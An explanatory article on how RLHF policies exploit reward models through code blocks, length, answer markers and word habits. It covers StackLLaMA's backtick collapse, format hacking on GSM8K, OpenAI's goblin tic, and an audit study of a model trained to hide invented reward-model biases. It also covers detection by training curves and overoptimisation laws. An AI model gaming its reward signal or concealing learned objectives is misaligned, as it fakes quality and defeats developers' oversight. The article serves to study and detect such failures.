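# How language models exploit reward models through code blocks and other formatting during RLHF

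## How a reward model is trained and how a policy learns from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when they can recognise a good answer but cannot write a rule to score one. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model (the policy) then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model over-values a surface feature, such as a code block (text set apart as program code), a list or bold type, training can fill the answers with that feature without improving their substance.

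The language model being trained is called the policy, and the model that scores its answers is the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts RLHF as one of three parts of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The other two are supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the result, as in mathematics. Developers often combine these methods. DeepSeek, for example, ended the training of its R1 model with a stage that mixed verifiable rewards and preference reward models. RLHF largely handles style, including formatting, and preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers cannot simply train a reward model to ignore layout, because a list is sometimes the better answer.

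### The three stages

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train a pretrained model to predict those answers token by token (a token is a word or part of one). According to Lambert's summary of the recipe, about 10,000 examples are enough. Developers use the fine-tuned model as the starting point of the policy, keep a frozen copy of it as the reference model, and usually build the reward model from it too.

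The second stage needs preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains that people compare answers instead of grading them because different people's scores are uncalibrated and noisy, while rankings give a more regular dataset. Labels can also come from existing user scores instead of hired raters. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, the recipe behind the StackLLaMA run in the next section, infers them from the scores users gave to answers on the Stack Exchange websites. It trains on 100,000 pairs and holds out 50,000 for evaluation.

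To turn a language model into a reward model, developers add a small linear layer that outputs a single number. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarisation and read that number only at the token that marks the end of the text. In one of their examples, the layer gives −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the last, so the summary's score is 0.65. Content, length and layout all affect the score, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

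In the third stage, the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage.

### The loss

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item has a strength p above zero, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If we write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j). Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training picks the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

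loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and notes that the loss ranks answers to the same prompt without establishing that any of them is good. A developer can therefore learn little just by comparing a score of 3 on one prompt with a score of 1 on another.

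### How a formatting bonus gets into the scores

Take a simplified reward model whose score has two parts: a value for the content, and a fixed bonus b for any answer with a code block. The pairs that matter are those in which exactly one answer has a block, because in all other pairs b cancels out of the difference. Suppose the answer with the block wins 70% of them, and nothing else that the model can detect explains the wins. The average loss over these pairs is

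−0.7 log σ(b) − 0.3 log σ(−b)

and its slope with respect to b is σ(b) − 0.7. At b = 0 the slope is −0.2, so the very first training step raises the bonus. The slope reaches zero where σ(b) = 0.7, which gives b = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers RLHF for another kind of generative model, puts the general rule this way: training adjusts the reward model's win probabilities until they align with the win rates in the data. A win rate of 60% would have produced a bonus of 0.41, and 90% a bonus of 2.20.

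With a 0.85-point bonus for code blocks, an answer that has one scores 0.35 points higher than an answer that doesn't, even if its content is worth 0.5 points less.

The same 70% can have different causes. Raters may like the look of code blocks, or they may be indifferent to them but prefer the answers that contain them, because people who format their code also tend to test it. The loss depends only on two scores and a label, so it is the same in either case. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity, since the label records which answer won but not which of its qualities made it win. In the paper's example, mathematics, determining whether an answer is correct requires symbolic checking, so the reward model relies on how detailed the solution is.

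Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when such features gain weight. They studied a policy that is log-linear in its features and trained directly on preference pairs, for which the loss reduces to the same kind of logistic regression. They separated causal features, which determine how good an answer is, from spurious ones, which only correlate with the labels. Spurious features gain weight in two ways. The first, mean bias, occurs when a feature is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, as in the code-block example. The policy learns such a feature "from the first gradient step". The second, correlation leakage, occurs when a feature tends to appear together with a real quality. The feature then gains some of the weight that belongs to that quality, even when it is equally common in preferred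 and rejected answers.

More data of the same kind does not help with either. Ten times as many pairs would bring the estimate closer to 0.85, when the right value might be zero. The theorem relies on an approximation for small score differences, and it guarantees a non-zero weight only "generically", because the two contributions in the formula can cancel. Within the approximation, they cancel if and only if the causal features fully account for the labels. A reward model that cannot run the code it scores is very unlikely to meet that condition.

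*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, a reward model may learn format preferences from the pairs and little about subtle truthfulness.

Real preference data contain such imbalances. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) counted formatting patterns in several datasets, including about 50,000 comparisons from the LMSYS Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In the Arena data, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of preferred answers and 15.8% of rejected ones, and voters also favoured bold text and lists. These counts don't show whether people voted for the formatting itself or whether better answers happened to have more of it, but a reward model trained on the data will tend to learn the pattern in either case.

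A reward model has a format bias if it scores answers with the same content differently because of their formatting. Zhang and colleagues consider a model unbiased if, given two answers that are identical except for one pattern, it favours the one with the pattern about 50% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning against the scores

In the third stage, training maximises the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

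E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The coefficient β scales the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from the policy, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It equals zero when each answer has the same probability under both models. Training code estimates it by sampling an answer from the policy, summing the log-probabilities each model assigns to the answer's tokens, and subtracting the reference model's sum from the policy's.

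Suppose the reference model puts a code block in 10% of its answers, the policy puts one in 90%, and nothing else has changed. The KL divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76 nats. The KL penalty is β times this figure and is meant to stop the policy from drifting into high-scoring gibberish. A later section examines how much it limits formatting exploits.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for this stage, makes an answer more likely if it scores above a learned estimate of the expected reward and less likely if it scores below. It also clips the updates to limit how much the policy changes in one step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer variant, replaces the learned estimate with the mean score of several answers sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts this mean from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard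 deviation of the group's scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, using the Bradley–Terry loss with β · log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest.

### Why the policy picks up the bonus early

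With the reward model's 0.85 bonus for code blocks, a policy that goes from using them in 10% of its answers to 90% raises its average score by 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.68, whatever the prompts are about. To gain the same 0.68 through content, the policy would have to give better answers about programming, tax law and cooking, which each require different knowledge.

Sampling also favours the code block, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already shows sometimes. A correct solution to a hard problem might appear in one of a hundred attempts, while in this example a block appears in ten of them. What the policy learns on one prompt also carries over to the next, so the updates add up. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that exploiting format in general is much easier than improving content, and that methods that keep scoring the policy's own latest answers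 can significantly amplify the bias. Best-of-8 sampling has a similar effect without any training. If the answers otherwise tie, it raises the share with a block from 10% to 57%, the probability that at least one of eight answers has one.

Under GRPO, even a tiny formatting bonus can matter, because rewards are divided by their standard deviation within each group. If eight answers tie on content and two of them earn a bonus for containing a code block, those two end up at about +1.7 and the other six at about −0.6, whether the bonus is 0.85 or 0.01. In a real group, content scores vary, which dilutes the effect, but when the answers to a prompt are all about equally good, formatting may determine the update.

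Training maximises the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score. The gold reward, which comes from people or a larger model and is not used in training, is a stronger measure of the answer quality developers want. Overoptimisation is continued training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy has become better at earning the proxy reward and can do so on new prompts too, so a developer who tests it on held-out prompts with the same reward model may see nothing wrong. In the code-block example, the proxy reward would rise by 0.68 while the gold reward stayed level, or fell once the policy began putting code blocks around ordinary prose.

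## Documented cases, from repeated backticks to goblins

The code-block example resembles a real case from 2023, when developers at Hugging Face trained policies that ended up writing little except the marks that open and close a code block. Other documented cases are less extreme and can be sorted into three kinds by what fills the answers. In degenerate repetition, the policy repeats a string until the text is useless. In overuse of a legitimate format, it takes a length or layout that suits some prompts and applies it where it doesn't help or where the user asked for something else. In a word habit, it keeps using a word or phrase that is unrelated to the topic.

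Someone judging a training run can spot degenerate repetition by reading a few answers. A single long answer or odd metaphor proves nothing, so detecting excessive length or overused metaphors requires counts over many answers.

### Degenerate repetition: the StackLLaMA run

Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada and colleagues at Hugging Face, which maintains the RLHF library TRL, published *StackLlama* in April 2023 as a hands-on guide to RLHF. They set out to train LLaMA 7B, the smallest of Meta's LLaMA language models, to give the kind of answer that users vote for on the Stack Exchange websites, which include Stack Overflow, where programmers ask about code.

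The preference labels came from users' votes. Some questions have dozens of answers and therefore many possible pairs, so the developers took at most ten pairs per question. They trained the reward model in a single pass over the 100,000 training pairs.

Hugging Face calculated that training every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model takes at least 70 gigabytes of memory, and that intermediate values push the total past what an 80-gigabyte processor can hold. The developers therefore compressed the weights to an 8-bit form of about 7 gigabytes, froze them, and trained only low-rank adapters, which are small extra layers on top of some of the existing ones. The policy and the reference model could then share one frozen base, with PPO changing only the policy's adapter.

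The developers released their model after "many experiments, failed runs and hyper-parameter sweeps". In some runs the reward rose suddenly. When the developers read the policy's answers, they found mostly repetitions of ```, the three backticks that mark the start and end of a code block. They attributed this to the reward model having learned that Stack Exchange answers with code blocks usually rank higher than answers without them.

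Rewarding backticks made sense for Stack Exchange, since an answer to a programming question is usually more useful with code in it. But the reward model failed when it scored text unlike anything in its training data. People don't post pages of bare backticks, so presumably no preference pair showed such an answer losing. The value that the reward model had learned to place on backticks in real answers then carried over to answers that contained nothing else.

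The repetition is harder to explain than the backticks. With a fixed bonus, like the 0.85 points in the earlier example, the policy would have earned the whole bonus with its first code block. Either the score kept rising with each additional backtick, or the policy fell into a loop that the reward model didn't penalize. The guide's description fits both explanations.

The developers saw the problem "fairly rarely" and expected the KL penalty to counteract such exploits in general. But their recipe already included a KL penalty, so the failed runs presumably had one too, perhaps with too small a coefficient. The case is good evidence that this failure happens, because nobody could mistake pages of backticks for a better answer, but "fairly rarely" is too vague to establish how often.

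Hugging Face also released the reward model. Its model card, *Llama-se-rm-peft*, warns about the demographics of Stack Overflow's users and about incorrect answers, but doesn't mention code blocks. A developer who read only the card would have had no reason to test for them.

### Overuse of a legitimate format: length

Six months later, in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied answer length, which is much easier to defend than a row of backticks. Researchers had noticed for years that answers get longer during RLHF, and had mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement in reward was due to length.

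They trained LLaMA 7B on three sets of preference pairs. The first was the Stack Exchange data, again with 100,000 pairs and following Hugging Face's implementation. The second was 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions, from WebGPT. The third was 40,000 synthetic pairs from RLCD. A language model wrote both answers in each of these pairs, and the prompt for the worse one included an instruction to be unhelpful, for example.

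To separate the effect of length from everything else, they sorted answers into 20-token-wide length buckets and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket. Any gain within a bucket couldn't come from a shift towards longer answers. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 points and the gain within buckets was 0.02.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
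| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the fine-tuned model, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the fine-tuned model, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The last row comes from an experiment that replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. L was 156, 250 and 120 for the three datasets. This reward depends only on length, yet it produced nearly the same win rates as the trained reward models.

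The win rates came from simulated judges built on OpenAI's models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may prefer long answers too. But length alone doesn't explain the win rates. As a control, they sampled eight answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the policy trained on the length reward, and won only 48% of comparisons. On RLCD they were also longer than the policy's answers, and won 52%. So training for length must have changed the answers in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and pushed the policy towards fuller descriptions. When they removed the penalty, the length-only win rate fell from 64% to 51% on RLCD and from 56% to 53% on WebGPT, but barely changed on Stack Exchange.

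Length belongs with the legitimate formats because a longer answer is sometimes more informative, and some of the extra length in these runs may have helped readers. The problem is that the reward models gave higher scores to longer answers and provided little guidance that a simple formula couldn't.

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the label in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack Exchange pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet when Singhal and colleagues compared eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD.

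To find out how a mild imbalance became such a strong correlation, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each pair during training, measured as the difference between the two scores. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, which means the model learned little from them. When the difference was large, the model had usually given the longer answer the higher score, including when it was wrong.

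If a reward model has learned little besides length, its scores will correlate highly with length even if the bonus for length is small, because correlation measures how much of the variation in the scores goes along with length. WebGPT's reward model fits this description, since it agreed with the labels 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer.

These results are from 2023 and a 7-billion-parameter model, so on their own they are weak evidence about current reward models. Length has remained a problem, though. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies using GPT-5 to score their answers. They report that these policies wrote answers 30% longer than policies that learned partly from fixed rules. Some of the differences in average length they list are larger, such as 1,462 for a policy trained on GPT-5's scores and 986 for one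 trained with their own system. GPT-5 also graded the chat answers in the final evaluation and gave its highest grade to the policy trained on its own scores, so that grade can't be used to determine whether the extra length was useful.

### One answer format for every problem

The same experiments produced a more dramatic failure. Feng and colleagues were testing a system in which a language model chooses or writes a reward function for each prompt. For comparison, they trained policies with three conventional reward models, two Skywork models and Seed-X, on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. They trained one of the policies, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, using GRPO for 80 steps with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001.

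The math prompts came from two datasets with different rules for the final answer. Prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, required the model to write "####" before its answer. Those from Hendrycks-MATH, a harder set, required the answer to be inside "\boxed{}", a typesetting command that draws a box. After training with any of the three conventional reward models, Qwen3-8B scored zero on GSM8K. Its percentage scores on several sets were as follows.

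| Reward during training | GSM8K | Hendrycks-MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.99 | 19.80 | 3.33 | 0.00 |
| Skywork, based on Llama | 0.00 | 35.80 | 10.00 | 6.67 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen | 0.00 | 67.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Seed-X | 0.00 | 72.60 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Fixed rules, including exact match in mathematics | 95.30 | 53.80 | 20.00 | 10.00 |

Feng and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies now used the box for every problem, and the automatic scorer for GSM8K evidently didn't accept it. A model that improves on Hendrycks-MATH has not forgotten grade-school arithmetic. The two AIME sets, from a mathematics competition, contain only 60 problems in total, so the small differences there mean little.

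The paper calls this "Format Hacking", and part of the evidence supports the name. About a third of the model's GSM8K answers satisfied the scorer before training and none did afterwards, so reinforcement learning removed a behaviour that the prompt explicitly required. This happened with three different reward models, none of which rewarded the correct marker enough for the policy to keep it.

The zeros don't show that the policy exploited a format bias, however, because that would require the reward models to score a boxed answer higher than the same answer after "####". A reward model might give both versions the same score. In that case, if the policy becomes more likely to use the box on Hendrycks problems, where the box is correct, the habit can spread to GSM8K without changing the reward, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 will do little to prevent this.

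The second explanation, that the policies failed to follow an instruction and the reward models failed to penalise them for it, seems more likely, or at least assumes less. This fault is the opposite of the code-block one, because the reward model treats two formats alike when the prompt makes only one of them right. But the reward models may also have favoured boxed answers, for instance if these were common in the good solutions they had learned from. Scoring the same GSM8K solutions with each ending would distinguish between the two explanations.

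In the run with fixed rules, which rewarded exact matches, Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score rose from 31.99% to 95.30% within the same 80 steps. Most of that jump more plausibly came from learning which marker to write than from learning arithmetic, which suggests that the model was already losing many points to format before training. Feng and colleagues set the reward to zero whenever the model failed to enclose its reasoning in the proper tags, and they could have enforced the answer marker the same way.

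Results with a second policy, Llama-3.1-8B, are less clear. Its GSM8K score fell from 60.50% to between 1.21% and 16.15% with the three conventional reward models, but its Hendrycks-MATH score also fell, by 2 to 8 points. Even the fixed rules lowered its GSM8K score, to 42.38%. Format may have contributed to these losses, but they also had another cause. Feng and colleagues diagnose format hacking only for Qwen3-8B.

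When a benchmark score collapses during RLHF, an easy way to check whether the policy has lost an ability is to rescore the same answers with a program that accepts either format. If the score mostly recovers, the policy can still solve the problems but has stopped following the formatting instruction.

### Word habits: OpenAI's goblins

A reward can favour a word just as it can favour a code block. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", such as the frequent use of "delve". Because any word can be appropriate in some context, the review recommends comparing a model's output with text of a similar kind written for a similar audience.

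OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, though these increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

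The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI looked at where the words came from. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT was "Nerdy". Its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message, described a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

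The prompt explained some of this, but not why the words became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave the outputs with creature words higher scores on average.

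Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks invite both goblins and high scores, but the answers can still differ in other ways. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The word may have raised the score by itself, or it may have accompanied other things that did. Moya and colleagues use the term "correlation leakage" to describe how a reward model that learns from preference pairs can come to reward a feature that only accompanied the preferred qualities. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would have measured the effect of the word alone. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

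Goblins also appeared in answers to users who had never selected the Nerdy personality, even though the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases, because the policy carried the habit it had learned with the prompt into answers without it. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 4% to 8%, the rate without it might have doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%.

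Later training could then strengthen the tic. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of the high-reward outputs mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them from those examples, even without a reward for doing so. Its own outputs may then become training examples too. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

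In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, where the habit was strongest, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. These two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, so the habit no longer depended on that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's developer prompt in Codex to suppress the mentions.

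The goblin case involves vocabulary rather than formatting, but the mechanism is the same as in the code-block example, with a word in place of the block. OpenAI mentions only a "reward signal", so it may not have been a reward model trained on preference pairs, but the policy responds to it the same way in either case. The fault was harder to notice than the one in StackLLaMA. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that make an evaluation collapse or a training metric spike, and a single goblin in an answer could even be charming.

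Other researchers have since used the goblin habit as a test case in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned behaviour carries over between contexts. To build a dataset, they had Qwen3-4B answer 10,000 user messages from an open fine-tuning dataset, using a system prompt that combined the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt with an instruction to always include a goblin. They kept only the answers that complied. In one, a user asks for the time in Perth and the model begins with ancient goblin wisdom. Fine-tuning on these answers reproduces the stage at which the habit spreads through reused outputs, but involves no reward model.

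In a much smaller example, a reward model over-valued a phrase before any policy had exploited it. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examined the internal features of a preference model (another name for a reward model). Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the answer "France's capital is Paris" clearly raised its score. One internal feature responded to "No problem" only after a "Thank you". Switching it off lowered the score considerably, but in most of the variants tested the score stayed above that of the plain answer, so other parts of the model must have been rewarding the politeness too.

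### Biases taught on purpose

OpenAI's investigation began because somebody happened to notice the goblins and asked for a count. In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up an experiment without such a clue. They taught a language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them. Teams of researchers tried to discover what was wrong with the model, and not all succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

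Several of the beliefs concern code style. According to the examples that Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, list, the model learned that reward models:

- penalise semicolons in JavaScript and nullable types in Kotlin;
- favour parentheses for all method calls in Scala;
- favour full syntax in Perl scripts;
- favour a Swift construction that uses an exclamation mark to skip a check for missing values.

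Others are unrelated to code. One is that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Another is that any mention of a chemical element should include its atomic number in brackets.

Marks and colleagues invented these preferences, so they are not evidence that real reward models penalise semicolons. They are useful because they show how hard a narrow habit can be to find. Each applies only in a specific context, so an auditor who never asks for a Perl script will never see the one about Perl. The StackLLaMA developers could find their problem by reading almost any answer from a failed run, whereas an auditor could read a great many answers without noticing a habit confined to one programming language.

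Kocher and colleagues looked for the 52 beliefs by comparing the model with the version from before fine-tuning. They ran both models on the same ordinary text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents. At every position, the method records the 100 candidate next tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. On an open replication with Llama 3.3 70B, the ranking included tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin" came fifth and "chocolate" eighth, behind several spellings of "AI".

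A developer could make the same comparison between a policy and its reference model after RLHF, since it needs only the two models' token scores. The result is a ranked list of topics to investigate. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" in the ranking would know to request some Kotlin code, but not that the problem is nullable types. The ranking also depends on the text used for the comparison. One of the beliefs was that Spanish answers score higher if they mention a colour, and the colour words appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

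## Reading the training curves

Kocher and colleagues' method compares finished models, so developers can use it only after they have paid for the training run. During training, they can look for exploits in the curves that the training code logs. A sudden exploit, like the one that filled StackLLaMA's answers with backticks, is easy to see there. But every curve can look normal during a slow drift towards more formatting, so developers also have to count the formatting in the model's answers.

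### What a PPO run logs

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in the TRL library, lists 17 logged metrics. These matter most for format exploits:

- Score: the proxy reward, averaged over the policy's latest answers.
- KL divergence: measured from the reference model.
- Penalised reward: the score minus the KL penalty.
- Entropy: how unpredictable the policy's answers are.
- End-of-text tokens: a count that indicates how many answers the policy finished instead of running into the length limit.

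Answer length is not on the list, so developers have to log it themselves. They also need it to interpret the entropy and KL penalty curves, because TRL sums both quantities over all the tokens of an answer. If answers went from 100 tokens with 1 nat of entropy per token to 200 tokens with 0.6 nats per token, the entropy curve would rise from 100 to 120 nats even though each token had become more predictable. Dividing by the answer length removes this effect.

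TRL also logs the KL between the policy and its previous version. This value can stay small throughout a run in which the policy moves far from the reference model in many small steps, so it can't replace the KL against the reference model.

Reward model scores have no natural unit, so a developer can't compare the size of a rise across two reward models without rescaling the scores. OpenAI's early code, which Huang and colleagues reproduced, rescaled them so that the scores of the reference model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A rise of 0.8 then means 0.8 standard deviations of the reference model's scores.

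Hugging Face says the penalised reward "should keep going up" if training works as intended. A flat curve is good evidence of broken code, but a rising one doesn't rule out an exploit, because PPO raises this reward whether or not the answers improve.

The table shows how the curves typically move. The middle column describes degenerate repetition. The last column is partly inference, because researchers can't report curves for faults they haven't noticed.

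| | Healthy training | Sudden exploit | Slow format drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Rises, then flattens | Jumps | Rises, then flattens |
| KL divergence | Rises steadily | Jumps with the score | Rises steadily |
| Penalised reward | Rises | Jumps, if the score outgrows the penalty | Rises |
| Entropy per token | Falls gradually | Collapses | Falls gradually |
| Answer length | Often grows early on | Often climbs to the limit | Grows slowly or not at all |
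| End-of-text tokens | Stable | May drop | Stable |

Responses often get longer early in training, even in runs that go well. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a PPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model in which length and score rose together at first. The model's developers watched standard benchmarks, such as GSM8K, and treated a decline in any of them as the signal to stop.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommends watching KL divergence, answer length and perplexity (a measure of how hard a text is to predict) to detect sudden failures. Its collapsed policy wrote longer answers with lower perplexity, as one would expect of a model repeating itself. The rewards also developed a long tail, meaning a few answers scored far above the rest. Such a tail may barely change the mean. If 2% of answers use an exploit that adds 10 points, the mean rises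 by only 0.2, but the 99th percentile rises by several points. Logging the top percentiles along with the mean therefore gives an earlier warning.

### A lookalike fault: KL below zero

The penalised reward can also rise because of an error in how the code samples answers, which is unrelated to the reward model. A negative KL divergence in the logs is a sign of this error. The true divergence is never negative, but the logged estimate can be if the log-probabilities don't reflect the way the code samples answers.

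Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* lists top-k sampling, which draws each token from only the k most probable candidates, as one cause of negative KL estimates. Suppose k is 2, and the reference model gives each of its top two tokens a probability of 0.45. The policy lowers both to 0.30 and spreads the remaining 0.40 over many unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling still picks one of the same two tokens with equal odds, so the text doesn't change. The KL estimate for the token is ln(0.30/0.45), or −0.41 nats, although the true divergence at that position is at least 0.31 nats.

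Over 50 such tokens, the estimate is about −20 nats. The code subtracts β times the estimate from the reward, so with TRL's default β of 0.05, the policy gains about 1 point even though its answers are no different. As Hugging Face points out, learning to gain reward this way can be much easier than learning the behavior the reward model is meant to encourage.

A minimum answer length can have the same effect. It blocks the end-of-text token until the answer is long enough. If the policy puts most of its probability on that token, the tokens sampled instead all have low probability under the policy.

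This fault makes the penalised reward climb above the score, whereas a format exploit raises the score itself. A negative KL estimate for a single answer is normal, so only a batch average that stays below zero points to a fault. Sampling from the policy's full distribution, with top-k and top-p filtering off and no minimum length, fixes it.

Mishandling the sampling temperature can cause the opposite error. The code should divide the model's raw token scores by the temperature before it computes log-probabilities. When Huang and colleagues omitted this step in an informal test, KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse, which a developer could easily mistake for overoptimisation.

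### What happens to the gold reward

None of the logged curves shows the gold reward. Measuring it throughout a run would take a great many human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for validation.

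Gao et al. (2022) trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a gold reward model. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The gold model scored the resulting answers but was not used in the optimisation. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero.

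The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much quality the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and b measures how quickly that gain shrinks.

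For best-of-n, KL depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula hasn't been tested on its predictions in the same way, and it can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

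Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the KL is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, so its decline is more gradual.

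Meanwhile the proxy reward kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. Its curve showed no sign of the point where the gold reward began to fall, so a developer who watches only the proxy reward can't tell when that happens.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy chose "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. With n = 100, it chose an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. With n = 30,000, the answer was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts, so a few answers are not enough to locate a peak.

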